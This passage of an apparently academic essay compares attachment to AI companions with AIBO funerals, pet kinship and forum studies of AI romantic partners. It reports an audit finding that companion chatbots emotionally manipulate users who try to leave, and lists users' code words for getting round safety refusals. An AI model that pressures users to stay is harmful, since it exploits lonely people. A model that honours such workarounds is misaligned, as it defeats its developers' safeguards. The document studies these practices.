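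Like Willerslev's Yukaghir hunters, Ōi laughed a good deal and performed the rites anyway. If a survey asks people like him whether their AI companion is conscious, their answers will reveal little about how they treat it.

White and Katsuno's evidence for this comes mostly from Ōi, a few other priests, Norimatsu and Matsunaga. All of them had thought about robots as part of their work, and several had already told their stories to journalists. White and Katsuno acknowledge the risk of relying too heavily on an entertaining monk. Their article includes little from the owners who posted their robot dogs to A-FUN. The letters Suzuki quotes from these owners sound sadder and less playful than the priest does.

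### Rites for needles and dolls

Ōi's ceremony belongs to a familiar type, though he insisted that no other priest held one like it. It is a kuyō, a Japanese memorial rite held for people, animals and some objects. Kretschmer's *Mortuary Rites for Inanimate Objects* (2000) lists needles, dolls, combs, clocks, shoes and semiconductors among the objects. People have held kuyō for needles since the Edo period, which began in 1603. They stick their old needles into a block of tofu to give them a soft place to end up after years of piercing tough cloth.

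Kretschmer attended needle services at Tokyo temples in 1996 and 1998 and asked people why they had come. She spoke to kimono seamstresses, a man who sewed by machine, a young tattooist and a haiku teacher looking for material. Those who had brought needles said they wanted to thank them, to stay safe while sewing or to become more skilful. Some of the needles were still in perfect condition. Only one person, an old woman, said needles were frightening, although Japanese folklorists often explain such rites by a fear that a discarded object's spirit will take revenge. Kretschmer also warns against a sentimental reading. She thinks the gratitude could come from duty as much as from affection, and that the custom might not have survived if the tailoring trade had not revived it in the twentieth century.

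Dolls are a closer match for AIBO because an owner may have lived with one for decades. In *Things that Believe*, Gygi (2018) studied how people in Tokyo and the Kyoto area got rid of belongings they found hard to throw away. None of them spoke of a spirit living in an object. Their difficulty was practical, since they could not keep the object, sell it or put it in the bin. A rite gave them a correct way to dispose of it, whatever they believed. One of them, Noriko, had accumulated lucky charms and ornaments that other people had given her. After disposing of them through the official route, she had no regrets and was proud that she had burdened nobody else.

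The dolls used to be burned, but the service can be held without burning them. At a temple in Nara Prefecture in 2012, Gygi watched a service, attended by about a hundred people, at which the priests instead burned wooden sticks bearing the participants' names. The dolls stood nearby and later went to a disposal company, because many modern dolls are plastic. A-FUN's reuse of its robots after the service also has a precedent in a shrine that, according to Kretschmer, had begun giving plastic dolls to children's charities after purifying them.

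Kuyō for AIBOs therefore adapted an existing custom for parting with things. This supports the idea that a farewell rite helps people let go, but it also suggests a limit, since kuyō help people who have an object and don't know what to do with it.

### Whether Japanese animism explains the funerals

The popular explanation is that the Japanese find spirits in robots because they are animists, who have always found them in rivers and rocks. Two anthropologists have offered versions of it. Anne Allison wrote in 2006 of a "techno-animism" in Japanese consumer culture, and Jennifer Robertson wrote in 2010 that robots are living things in the universe of Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion. Japanese roboticists often say much the same. So does Ōi, who in the prayer credits the Japanese with a special sensibility that could save civilisation.

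Gygi's *Robot Companions* challenges this explanation most directly. Gygi argues that little is known about early Shinto, and that its image as a gentle nature religion owes much to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s who were looking for a national identity. In the early 1980s, many Japanese factories held ceremonies to consecrate new industrial robots, but they stopped as robots became common. Beliefs rooted in an ancient religion should not have faded so quickly. Gygi also thinks the explanation serves a government that wants to present Japan as the home of robotics and would rather develop robot carers than admit foreign care workers.

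Other scholars object on different grounds. Jolyon Thomas, who studies Japanese religion, points out that "animism" and "animation" share a root but are different things, so the popularity of robot cartoons does not demonstrate a belief in spirits. Gygi criticises Robertson's earlier appeal to Shinto, while White and Katsuno credit her with showing how roboticists read animism back into the past, in ways that involve nationalism and ideas about gender. White and Katsuno treat the sense that a robot is alive as something people learn by playing with robots and companies try to produce because it sells.

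The numbers are also evidence against a national explanation. By April 2018, A-FUN had arranged funerals for about 800 AIBOs, roughly half of one percent of those that Sony sold. That share understates how many owners were attached, since many kept their robots or lived abroad. Even so, many Japanese owners threw theirs away, which is hard to explain if a shared animism is enough to make people treat a robot dog as kin. Culture seems to have influenced what attached owners did, since they had temples, priests and a customary rite to turn to, which an American with a broken robot would not have had. Cross-country surveys would be needed to find out whether culture also makes attachment more common.

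A better explanation is the people around the robot. Waki Kamino's fieldwork in Japan led her and her colleagues to emphasise the communities in which owners and makers teach one another how to treat the machines. Tech Briefs' *People, Not Design Features, Make a Robot Social* describes owners of Sony's newer robot dog celebrating a robot's birthday at a Tokyo café that hosts weekly meetings. Makers play along, sending customers pictures of their robot in "hospital" and news of its "diagnosis". These communities give an owner plenty of support for treating her robot as a living thing. The user of an AI companion usually has to look for such support online and may not find any.

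### Soldiers and care workers

Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 members of US military bomb-disposal teams for a study she completed in 2013, and later published a book, *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces* (2016). These teams drive a robot up to an explosive by remote control so that nobody has to walk there. Many of the soldiers had named their robots, and some had painted the name on the side. When an explosion destroyed one, they felt angry or sad, and some talked of holding a funeral. They also told Carpenter that these feelings did not affect their work, and they kept sending robots towards bombs because that was the robots' purpose.

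These Americans had no Shinto upbringing, which supports Hsu's view in *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity* that robot funerals reflect widespread human tendencies as well as Japanese attitudes. They also seem to have grown fond of their robots for a different reason than AIBO's owners did. Some operators thought of the robot as an extension of themselves. Gygi distinguishes this kind of animation, in which a skilled user and a tool become one, from the kind that begins when a thing resists. An AIBO seemed like someone because it ignored its owner, but a bomb-disposal robot was useful only if it did exactly what its operator wanted.

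People can therefore be sad about losing a machine and still be ready to sacrifice it. This suggests that someone who relies on a chatbot at work may miss it after a shutdown they didn't try to prevent. An obvious weakness of the evidence is that a soldier would be unlikely to admit hesitating to risk a robot when a colleague's life was at stake. Carpenter herself was concerned that attachment could affect battlefield decisions.

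In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a case in which most people felt very little for the robots around them. He spent months in a Japanese nursing home that was trying out three robots: a lifting machine called Hug, a furry seal called Paro and the humanoid Pepper, which led exercise sessions. They were supposed to save labour, but staff had to move them, set them up and watch over them, and the robots fell out of use. Care workers gave up on Hug after a few days because it took too long to wheel from room to room. When Pepper led the exercises, a care worker had to stand beside it and do the movements too.

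One resident did become attached to Paro, and would not eat or go to bed without it. This made more work for the staff, who had to keep an eye on her and the seal. She and the staff lived in the same country and dealt with the same machine, so neither Japanese culture nor Paro's design can explain why only she became attached. A more likely reason is that she had the seal for company, while the staff had to manage it. AIBO's owners had chosen their robots and paid more than $2,000 for them, whereas the nursing home's robots were chosen by its management.

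An employee whose company installs a chatbot is in much the same position as Wright's care workers. This suggests the employee will welcome an update that saves time, resent one that adds work, and rarely mourn the old version. But the inference rests on one nursing home and three machines that did not work very well, and a chatbot that does its job may win more affection than Hug did.

### The prediction from robots

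We can infer from the AIBO case that when a maker withdraws support, attached owners will first try to repair and preserve what they have, and that a farewell rite will help them let go when that fails. White and Katsuno did not make this prediction about chatbots. Nor did Kamino and colleagues, but they did recommend that designers of social robots give owners a satisfying way to end the relationship.

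Later fieldwork supports the first half. In 2023, Kamino and colleagues talked to 13 owners of three newer robots: Sony's aibo (relaunched in 2018), Sharp's small humanoid RoBoHoN, and LOVOT, a furry robot on wheels. The manufacturers still supported all three, but several owners were already stockpiling parts. One woman had chosen an aibo over a real dog because she feared losing a pet, and now feared the end of Sony's support more than anything else. The owners came from an earlier study of robot communities, so they were probably more devoted than most.

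Robot owners disagreed about what they would want to preserve. Sharp and the maker of LOVOT both offered to move a robot's memory into a new body when the old one was beyond repair. One LOVOT owner said he would be grateful for this if his robot burned in a fire. An aibo owner said she wouldn't know how to take it in if she were given a new body with all the old memories. Another man had inherited an aibo from his mother, who had spent her last moments with it in hospital. It kept mistaking him for her and seemed to look for her every day, so he and his wife erased its memory. They still played with it at the hour his mother used to. The prediction from animism, that people will try to move a persona to a new host, would hold for the LOVOT owner but perhaps not for the other two.

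Most of the 13 were more worried about what would happen to the robot after their own deaths. Three friends had promised to look after one another's aibos. These owners felt they owed something to a machine, which is part of what personhood means, but their own convenience also mattered a good deal. The wife of the man who had reset his mother's aibo often worried about who would care for it when she died, then laughed and said she turned it on and off whenever it suited her.

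There is less evidence for the second half of the prediction. Emiko Norimatsu said that owners usually reacted well after a service and were glad their robots could be useful, but she helps run the company that arranged the services and needed the parts. One owner wrote in a letter that it was a relief to know there would be a prayer for the robot. No researcher compared owners who had a service with similar owners who did not, or measured anyone's grief before and after. Owners who donate a robot may also have already begun to let go of it. The chance to save other AIBOs, rather than the chanting, could have helped them.

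The most important difference between an AIBO and an AI companion is that an AIBO's owner kept its body, whereas a model that runs on the developer's computers leaves the user with nothing to repair or bury.

| What an AIBO's owner could do | What the user of a hosted companion can do |
|---|---|
| Pay an independent firm to repair it | Ask the developer to restore the model, since nobody else can |
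| Keep it on a shelf after it stopped working | Keep saved conversations, which no longer reply |
| Give it up so that other robots could run | Nothing comparable |
| Leave it to a friend or relative | Share the account for as long as the service lasts |

A-FUN could repair an AIBO without Sony's help because former Sony engineers could take one apart. No group of former employees can do this for a model that exists only on a company's servers. If users feel the same urge to repair, they can instead pressure the company or use what they have saved to rebuild the persona on another system. The fieldwork on robots therefore predicts more open conflict with the developer than AIBO's owners had with Sony. But people who run a companion on their own computers with a downloaded model still have a working copy when the developer stops supporting it, so they should behave much more like AIBO's owners.

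Kuyō give people a way to dispose of dolls and robots. A farewell for a hosted model cannot do this, because there is no object to dispose of. People have still held farewells for AI models. If these help, it must be for another reason, such as the company of others who have lost the same thing.

AIBO's owners also had some control over when their robot's life ended. Emiko Norimatsu said that for some owners the end came when no repair was possible, and for others when they could no longer look after the robot. Sony's withdrawal made keeping an AIBO harder and more expensive, but owners still decided when to stop. When a developer retires a hosted model, it chooses the date for all its users.

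## What fieldwork on pets says about animals as family

One of the aibo owners chose a robot over a real dog because she feared losing a pet, presumably to death. But a pet can also lose its place in the family while it is alive and healthy. The anthropologist Dafna Shir-Vertesh saw this happen in southern Israel, where she followed couples and their animals as the couples' lives changed.

### Couples who called their pets babies

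*Flexible Personhood* (Shir-Vertesh, 2012) is based on fieldwork with 52 couples between 2001 and 2007. They were Jewish, heterosexual, fairly well off and in their twenties or thirties, and nearly all had dogs or cats. Shir-Vertesh interviewed about half of them one to three times and got to know the rest well, visiting many of them every few weeks for years. Some were her friends and others were recommended to her as animal lovers, so the couples were probably fonder of their pets than most owners are.

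At first, all the couples described the pet as central to their home, and members of 39 families compared it to a child or baby. One man said that he was his cat's father, "Period." The meaning of this comparison depended on the couple's plans for children. Of the 32 families who were expecting or considering a baby, 25 at some point described the pet as preparation for one. Shani insisted that she and her husband look after a cat or dog first, because she thought the way people treat animals shows what kind of parents they will be. Six families had decided against children, and in four of these the pet took a child's place. One couple gave their German shepherd, Marx, his own room with a sofa and toys.

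Seven months into Shir-Vertesh's study, a couple with a newborn told her they meant to give their dog away, and soon afterwards another family gave up a pet after a birth. She extended the study to see what happened to the others. In all, 33 families went through a major change, usually a birth but sometimes a divorce or a move. In 29 of them the pet lost standing, and six of those families gave it away. The other four had never called their pet a baby. So all the families in this group that had called their pet a baby demoted it, although 27 of the 33 kept the animal.

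### Albert's demotion

When Tamar was pregnant for the first time, she and her husband, Noam, called Albert, their miniature pinscher, their first baby. They arranged their days so that he had three walks and was never alone for long. Noam told the dog he would soon have a younger brother. Later in the pregnancy, Tamar said that Albert would come second, and Noam jokingly covered the dog's ears.

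After their son was born, Tamar said that Albert had been like a child and was now a pet. Noam said that living in the house did not make the dog part of the family. Tamar told Shir-Vertesh several times that Albert was good only for cleaning up scraps, "basically a vacuum cleaner", and half-jokingly offered him to her. Over the years, Albert grew thin, and nobody petted him during Shir-Vertesh's visits. He then disappeared, and the couple assumed he had died. Within a month they had a new dog. They seemed happy with her but didn't call her their baby.

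Shir-Vertesh calls this flexible personhood. People treat a pet as a person in the family, but they can reduce or withdraw that standing when their own lives change. Albert had behaved no differently, but his barking now woke a baby. In a short 2015 statement of the idea, she argues that the same animal can be a person to its owners at one time and merely an animal at another, so describing owners as ambivalent about animals, as scholars often do, is only partly right. A pet can also regain its standing. She met older couples with grown children who introduced their dogs as their children.

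The couples' affection was sincere. They enjoyed talking about their devotion and were embarrassed only when they admitted it had faded, and Shir-Vertesh saw no sign that anyone had planned to use an animal and then discard it. Maayan, a veterinary surgeon, was indignant about clients who refused to pay for their poodle's treatment after having twins. When she was pregnant herself, she said the baby would have to adjust to life with two dogs and a cat. She meant this, but after the birth she and her husband bought new sofas, kept the dogs mostly by the door or in the garden, and largely ignored them.

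Shir-Vertesh chose couples who were starting families, so she probably saw more pets demoted than she would have among retired people. She gives no figures on whether affection faded in the 19 families whose lives did not change much. She doubts that only Israelis behave this way and cites the millions of dogs that enter American shelters each year, but that figure doesn't show how many of them had ever been treated as a baby.

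### How British owners describe kinship with animals

*My Family and Other Animals* (Charles and Davies, 2008) draws on 193 interviews about family life in Swansea, Wales. The interviewers did not ask about animals, but 46 people mentioned them, and seven put them in a diagram of those who mattered most in their lives. Many made a joke of it or asked permission first, to see how the interviewer would react. One man said his fish would hardly belong in the diagram, then explained what good company they were. He was not indifferent to his fish, just as the laughing Yukaghir hunters were not indifferent to their spirits. One pregnant woman was already teaching her Yorkshire terrier that "he is a dog not a child", much as Tamar had begun to demote Albert before her son was born.

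The sociologist Nickie Charles later asked about animals directly. In *'Animals just love you as you are'*, Charles (2014) analysed 249 responses from volunteers who write about their daily lives for the Mass Observation Project, a British archive. Nearly half were over 60 and most were women, so they are not representative of the British population. But they wrote anonymously and did not have to worry about an interviewer's reaction.

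Several people felt that an animal had chosen them. A woman at a cat shelter heard a young cat miaowing at her and told her family, "He wants us". Another described a black tom who sat alone in a room for two years before he joined the household. People also valued animals for not being human. One divorced woman, whose brother had stopped speaking to her, found her cats "far more 'family'" than he was. A man who insisted that he was always the dominant partner in his dealings with animals had a cat that ignored everyone else in the house. He found its death as upsetting as human deaths, including those of friends and relatives.

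Many owners who are close to an animal also have children and friends, so Charles rejects the idea that pets merely replace people missing from their owners' lives. If AI companions resemble pets in this way, many of their users will not be isolated.

The owners in *Post-Human Families* (Charles, 2016) say a dog is family largely because they are responsible for it. They feed it, pay its vet and choose holidays where it can come too. The dog's dependence also gives them power over it, so its place in the family is never fully secure. One woman said her dogs had ranked below her children and had "come up a level" once the children left home.

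### Grief that other people dismiss

Many families do not get over a pet's death quickly, even though they can demote a pet so easily. For *No pets allowed*, Hyland (2026) surveyed 975 British adults, about a third of whom had lost a beloved pet. Nearly all of those had also lost a person they were close to, and 21 percent of the people with both kinds of loss said the pet's death had been the most distressing.

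Hyland also tested for prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis for intense, disabling grief that continues long after a death. The diagnostic manuals allow it only when a person has died. Among people whose worst loss was a pet, 7.5 percent otherwise met the criteria, compared with 7.8 percent for a close friend and 21.3 percent for a child. The pet figure represents only about six people, which is enough to show that such grief happens but too few to estimate how common it is.

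Mourners for pets also often feel ashamed or alone. Psychologists call this disenfranchised grief, meaning grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate, so the mourner gets little support. *A National Survey of Companion Animal Owners' Self-Reported Methods of Coping* notes that people who lose a pet usually have no funeral and no bereavement leave. The Kōfukuji temple, by contrast, held funerals for AIBO robot dogs. Someone grieving for an AI companion will probably meet even less understanding than a pet owner does, since most people have at least known somebody who loved a dog.

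The circumstances of a parting matter too. Peel and Riggs (2025), in *Beyond disenfranchized grief*, collected accounts of animals that died in Britain during and after the pandemic. Flinders University's *Hidden heartache of losing an animal companion* (2026) describes one woman who, under lockdown rules, had to hand her dog to a vet in a car park and could not be with him when he died. The researchers think such restrictions made the grief worse, though they had no comparable group of owners who parted from their pets normally.

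Some owners grieve deeply for a pet while others easily demote one, and both findings can hold partly because they usually involve different owners. Studies of mourning recruit people who still loved the animal when it died. Tamar and Noam would be unlikely to volunteer for one, and Ally, who found a new home for her dog Magda during her second pregnancy, had no death to report. Researchers who study only grieving users of AI companions will likewise miss everyone who had already lost interest.

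### Who gets the dog

When a couple separates, both partners may want the pet. *Trans-species Custody Battles and the Reframing of Kinship Ties* (Brandes, 2020) examines how American courts handle these disputes. In one case, Doreen Houseman and Eric Dare called their pug, Dexter, their son. A New Jersey judge treated Dexter as Dare's property, because Dare had bought him, and awarded Houseman money. Dexter stayed with her anyway, until Dare looked after him during her holiday and refused to give him back. She sued, and each of them spent about $20,000 on lawyers. They ended up sharing him, five weeks at a time.

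Other judges have refused to make such arrangements. In 1995, a Florida court said it had enough to do supervising arrangements for children. In 2002, a Pennsylvania court compared a visiting schedule for a dog called Barney to one for "a table or a lamp". But a New York court let an ageing cat stay in the home where he had been happy for four years, and Shir-Vertesh cites an Israeli judge who in 2004 considered what was best for a separating couple's animals. Brandes nevertheless concludes that most American judges acknowledge the feelings involved but still apply property law.

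The law therefore lags behind families who treat a pet as a child. *Chattel or Child* questions how far, because many owners also treat pets as disposable and can legally hand an animal to a shelter without penalty. Treating a pet as property suits people like Tamar better than people like Houseman. It also helps devoted owners, one of whom points out that nobody can take her dog because she owns it. Users of a hosted AI companion don't own the model it runs on, so they lack this protection.

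### The prediction from pets

People in these families love their pets but can still give them up, and the human normally decides when the bond ends. We can infer that people's bonds with AI companions will be sincere but will last only while they fit the user's life, and that users will resist most when someone else ends the bond. Neither Shir-Vertesh nor Charles made these predictions.

The fieldwork implies that a user who marries, has a baby or starts a demanding job will often let her AI companion go without a farewell, and may later feel embarrassed about how much it once meant to her. The same woman might have fought to keep it if the company had shut it down a month before the wedding. Her promises of lasting devotion will not predict whether she is still talking to it in three years, just as Maayan's promises did not predict how she would treat her dogs.

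The evidence that people resist when someone else ends the bond consists mostly of striking cases. Houseman went to court. Brandes also retells the story of a man who, when rescuers after Hurricane Katrina would not take animals, hid his cocker spaniel in a rubbish basket and smuggled him out by helicopter and bus. But most separating couples settle privately who keeps the pet, and some devoted owners give in. *Chattel or Child* quotes a study of people who gave up pets when they moved. They scored high on a measure of bonding and were sorry to part with their pets, but many rented their homes, had little money and faced landlords who restricted animals. Resistance therefore depends on what people are able to do as well as on how they feel. Users of an AI companion can complain online with very little effort, while rebuilding a persona elsewhere takes time and skill.

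A fair test would compare users who were once equally close to an AI companion, some of whom drifted away and some of whom lost it to a shutdown. The prediction would be wrong if those who drifted away grieved as much as those who lost it to a shutdown, or if most users stayed just as close to their companions after marrying or having children.

### How an AI companion differs from a dog

**A company can end the bond.** The developer of a hosted companion can withdraw it from every user on the same day, which no breeder can do with dogs. An owner may lose a pet to an illness, a former partner or a landlord, but she usually chooses when to have it put down or rehomed. Because the developer has this control, users are more likely to resist losing a companion than owners are to resist losing a pet, but only if the companion still suits them. For a user who has already lost interest, a shutdown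 is like hearing that a dog she gave away years ago has died.

**An AI companion talks, whereas owners have to supply their pets' side of the conversation.** Noam asked Albert whether he agreed with him, but Albert could neither agree nor object when the family stopped treating him as a child. An AI companion can ask its user where she has been, which may make it harder to neglect quietly. Speech gives a bond with an AI more ways to grow, but also more ways to go wrong. One of Charles's writers liked animals because "they don't argue", and a dog cannot say something hurtful or begin to sound like a stranger after an update.

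**An AI companion gives more care than it needs.** A dog needs walks, food and a vet, and these needs help to make it family, but they also compete with a baby's needs. An AI companion has no such needs and sheds no hair, so it might remain part of the family through changes at home that would end a dog's place there. But a family that has lost interest in its dog still has to feed it, and Ally admitted that she sometimes looked after Magda out of obligation. A user who loses interest in an AI companion can just stop opening the app.

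Some companies have made their AI companions act as if they need their users. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) distinguishes attachment from caregiving, the urge to comfort someone who seems distressed, and argues that AI companions can engage both. An audit of five large companion platforms found that all five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One companion told a user that it existed only for her. In an experiment with members of the general public, such tactics kept people engaged longer.

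A user in this position would have to give up a source of comfort and abandon someone who seems to need her. De Freitas predicts that the tactics will work best on people who are already attached, and that those who feel responsible for a companion will be more likely to let it replace human company. He suspects that older people who have lost relatives or pets are especially vulnerable, because they have fewer others to look after. These are still predictions, and people may have stayed in the conversation out of curiosity or annoyance, so longer engagement alone does not show that they wanted to give care.

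If De Freitas is right, an AI companion that pleads with users to stay will be harder to leave than the comparison with pets suggests, and fewer users will quietly drift away. The comparison should work better for companions that don't try to stop users from leaving.

De Freitas also compares pets and AI companions in a table. According to the table, both respond to us, are available, seem to have an inner life, do not judge us and invite care, but only AI companions also appear to understand and validate what we feel. He infers that AI companions should provoke unusually strong attachment. But the entries are his own judgments, and adding up features does not measure the strength of a bond. In a study he cites, Replika users expected to mourn losing a pet more than losing their AI companion. He also marks AI companions as reliably available, although he acknowledges that updates can make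 their support unreliable.

### Whether it matters that animals feel

Albert could be hungry, frightened or pleased to see someone, but people disagree about whether any AI system feels anything. A reasonable objection is that people love dogs because dogs love them back, so the comparison with AI fails if AI systems don't.

Albert's history is evidence against part of this objection. He went from first baby to vacuum cleaner after the baby was born, and his capacity to feel cannot explain the change because it stayed the same. That capacity might still have been necessary for him to be treated as a baby in the first place, and a study of only real animals cannot rule that out. The robot dogs are better evidence here, because some owners treated them as family while saying they were machines.

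People act on what they perceive and believe about an animal or machine, which may differ from what it feels. Charles's writers knew their cats' feelings only from what the cats did. The woman at the shelter felt chosen because one cat miaowed at her, and she could have been wrong about why it did. A chatbot can give much the same impression, though perhaps a weaker one, since it cannot stay in another room for two years as a cat can.

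A user's beliefs about whether her AI companion can feel probably matter most when she is the one who leaves. The couples Shir-Vertesh studied were embarrassed about neglecting an animal that could suffer. A user who is sure that her companion feels nothing has less reason for guilt, so she may leave it more easily than Ally left Magda. If a company takes the companion away, she can still resist for her own sake, while someone who believes it can suffer may also protest on its behalf. Researchers could check this by asking users what they believe before a company announces any shutdown, and recording how they part with the companion and what reasons they give.

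## What interviews and online fieldwork show about bonds with AI companions

People who turn to chatbots for company often bring up whether the machine feels anything before a researcher can ask. For *All the Lonely People* (2025), Garofalo and Vecchione, ethnographers at the research institute Data & Society, gathered diaries, interviews and focus-group discussions. Their participants often began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real and didn't truly think or feel, then described the comfort it gave them and the freedom to say what they couldn't say elsewhere. Participants repeatedly answered "When I'm alone" when asked at what point in the day they turned to a chatbot.

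The prediction from animism is that people can bond with a persona through repeated exchange without believing it is alive, and will try to move it elsewhere if they lose access to it. Five more studies of users help test this prediction. They also describe companions that plead with users to stay, on platforms that earn money when users stay.

### Whom the researchers studied

Two of the studies drew on MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) collected the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used a language model to sort them. A second model's sorting agreed only moderately with the first, so the percentages are rough. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 41,867 posts and comments from the same forum, surveyed 43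 people with AI companions and interviewed 13, eleven of them women. Eight of the 13 volunteered that they were neurodivergent, meaning autistic or with ADHD.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people from seven countries whose romantic relationships with AI companions began when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen of them shared chat histories after the interview, so the researchers could read what the companions had written as well as hear what users remembered. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) traces the same 16 people's relationships from beginning to end.

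Two studies used more traditional methods. *The Machine that Loved Me* (Nilsen, 2023) draws on anthropological fieldwork in San Francisco, interviews with chatbot users and time spent in their online groups. *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025) examines posts on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu from the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

Nearly everyone in these studies had chosen to talk about an AI companion. Someone who used a chatbot every day and felt nothing had no reason to join MyBoyfriendIsAI, so the studies can show how a bond forms but not what share of users form one. Most people in the studies seem to have talked about their companions in English. Lin read Chinese posts, and Chen and Hiniker also recruited on Xiaohongshu, but neither study is large enough to compare countries.

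### How a bond forms

None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed had set out to find a romantic partner. They had opened a chatbot for role-play, writing, job applications or advice about work. In the forum posts Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, only about a sixth said how the relationship started. Of those, roughly three in five said it began by accident and two in five said they had looked for it deliberately, so the figures are less one-sided than the paper's conclusion that AI companionship rarely begins on purpose. Members introducing themselves also tend to stress that they weren't looking for anyone, perhaps because this sounds less lonely.

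The younger people in Chen and Hiniker's study were more likely to have started talking to an AI for company. Several were lonely at university, worried about exams or unhappy with a human partner, and many used apps built for companionship. How these bonds begin therefore seems to depend partly on the product.

Fieldwork among the Nayaka suggested that people's purpose in approaching an animal affects whether they treat it as a fellow being or an object. If the same were true of chatbots, people who opened one for help with a job application should have kept treating it as a tool. These interviewees didn't, though nobody knows how many other applicants did. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which compares heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, treats "assistant" and "companion" as positions on a continuum along which the same chatbot can move.

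The next step is usually disclosure. A young woman preparing for a mathematics exam told her Replika that she was going to fail. Later she said she was afraid of ending up alone, and the chatbot replied that she had it. She told Chen and Hiniker that this was when it started to seem more like a person than a tool. A Brazilian student preferred confiding in ChatGPT because a secret he had told his girlfriend had spread through his whole circle of friends. He thought his secrets were "nothing" to a big company.

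Telling a companion personal things builds a bond partly because the companion brings them up again later. One woman felt that her companion cared about her when he mentioned something small she had told him long before. A man whose companion kept losing track of their conversations stopped telling her about arguments with his mother, because he would have had to explain everything again. The fieldwork on animism implied this about companions that remember nothing.

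Users then give the companion a name. One forum member opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, began adding "please", "thank you" and terms of endearment, and ended up calling it Edgar Bloom. Others ask the chatbot to choose its own name. Lee and colleagues found that some people like to discover a companion's personality gradually, while others write one in advance, as did an interviewee whose companion began as a television character. Those who discover the personality gradually fit Bird-David's account, in which people first interact with something and it becomes a person through those interactions. Those who write the character beforehand also bond with it, even though its personality came before the relationship.

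A companion that resists its user can seem like someone, but people also bond with companions that agree with them. AIBO's owners saw character in a robot that ignored them, and some of Lee and colleagues' participants considered it a milestone when their companion first "called out" their behaviour. But a student who used the Chinese app Maoxiang turned to her companion more often because she could count on him to agree with her.

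The chatbot sometimes makes the first romantic move. One woman's companion ended an essay for her by thanking "my human partner", and when she asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner. Other chatbots suddenly called their users "wife" or "husband".

Next, users develop shared routines with their companions. The Replika user who had worried about her exam texted her companion every night until she fell asleep, and stopped playing video games and calling her friends. A Character.AI user went from chatting two hours a day to chatting all day, and began skipping classes.

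Some users then adopt the customs of human courtship with their companions. A member of MyBoyfriendIsAI announced her engagement to her companion, Kasper, after five months. Kasper had described a ring for her, and she found several online and sent photographs for him to choose from. Another member wears rings for two companions, Michael and Eric, and held a role-played wedding in ChatGPT. Another woman marked a two-month anniversary with a picture made from her companion's instructions, and was delighted with it even though it showed him with two left arms.

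Nilsen explains such bonds with Tanya Luhrmann's work on absorption, the capacity to become so caught up in an imaginative practice that it affects what feels real. In *Kinning with Conversation*, an interview with dpyanov about his research, he says that users need a good deal of imagination and playfulness to bring a chatbot to life, a process he calls "kinning", or making others into relatives. One forum member showed this kind of imagination by writing a document that listed the companion's mood, health, sleep, hunger and recent reading, and having the chatbot pick a random number for each before they talked. Nilsen did not measure anyone's capacity for absorption, so we can't tell whether imaginative people bond more easily or whether people who have bonded put more imagination into it.

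These steps come from different people's recollections. No researcher followed anyone through all of them, and some people skipped most steps. An 18-year-old who declared her love to a companion on DeepSeek, a general-purpose chatbot, persuaded it to start a relationship in only three or four days.

### Keeping the persona the same

Chatbots forget things and companies change their chatbots, so users have to maintain a companion's persona. They do much of this by correcting the companion in conversation. One forum member advises telling a companion when a reply was "too sterile" and praising the replies that sound right. Others keep written records and use a range of methods described by Lee et al. and Pataranutaporn et al.

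| Method | What the user does | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Memory document | Records milestones and facts about both partners, then prunes the record when it grows too long | Continuity if the chatbot forgets or a chat disappears |
| "Voice DNA" | Has the companion describe its own style and saves the answer in the app's settings | Restoring its manner when it drifts |
| Anchor words | Repeats private phrases and shared jokes | Bringing back a familiar manner after an update |
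| Code words | Replaces a word that might trigger a refusal, such as "glow" for "love" | Getting round safety restrictions |
| Porting | Copies the records and instructions into another company's chatbot | Keeping the persona after leaving a platform |

One interviewee saved a statement in which her companion described himself as "wire-borne", in case she ever needed to remind him who he was. She has to maintain the bond with a text file, much as the Nayaka had to keep talking to their devaru through the night. This is also similar to A-FUN's repairs to AIBO, except that she can't access the machine and can only change the instructions she gives it.

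A chatbot that receives a detailed description of a character will usually imitate it, so these methods probably work to some extent. But the evidence for them is testimony from people who are pleased with the result. One forum member credits backups and a small daily ritual with preserving a companion through the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Nobody has compared users who kept such records with similar users who didn't.

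### Knowing that it is software

A user with post-traumatic stress disorder who had spent three years with a Replika told Nilsen that knowing it wasn't "real" was exactly what made it appealing. Another user said she had fallen hard for "a piece of code that lacks sentience". Lee and colleagues interviewed a family therapist who loves her companion, knows that he isn't human and doesn't love her back, and finds this perfectly logical. Such statements come from several studies and from users of different platforms, so they are strong evidence that a user can bond with an AI companion without believing it is alive.

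Learning how the software works doesn't seem to end these bonds either. Lee and colleagues found that people learned more about the technology as their relationships deepened, and used that knowledge to excuse out-of-character behaviour. A member of MyBoyfriendIsAI regularly questions a companion called Wren about the code and probability behind his answers, and says this made their feelings for him stronger. If Guthrie were right that people see persons where they are unsure what they are looking at, this knowledge should have weakened the bond. However, people who lost interest after learning how a language model works would probably not have been in the study. One interviewee with technical expertise thinks a better understanding would make people less dependent.

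Users' beliefs about their companions are less settled than the disclaimers suggest. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants either wondered whether they might one day share a world with their companion outside the computer or firmly believed they would. One imagined waking in his companion's arms after his death. Another was cycling home in tears when he thought he heard something behind him, and he stopped to see whether his companion had come to look for him. A third said he thought of his companion as a real person only when he was depressed, so his answer to a one-time survey would depend on the day he took it.

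The cyclist later concluded that by then he had become fixated on his companion. His bond came before his belief, as Bird-David's account implies, but one man's recollection is only weak evidence for it.

Posts on MyBoyfriendIsAI are a poor source on what members believe their companions are, because the moderators ban discussion of whether AI is conscious, which they say derails the forum. A model classified just over 1 percent of the posts as treating a companion as fully human, but members who believe this may have learned not to write it there.

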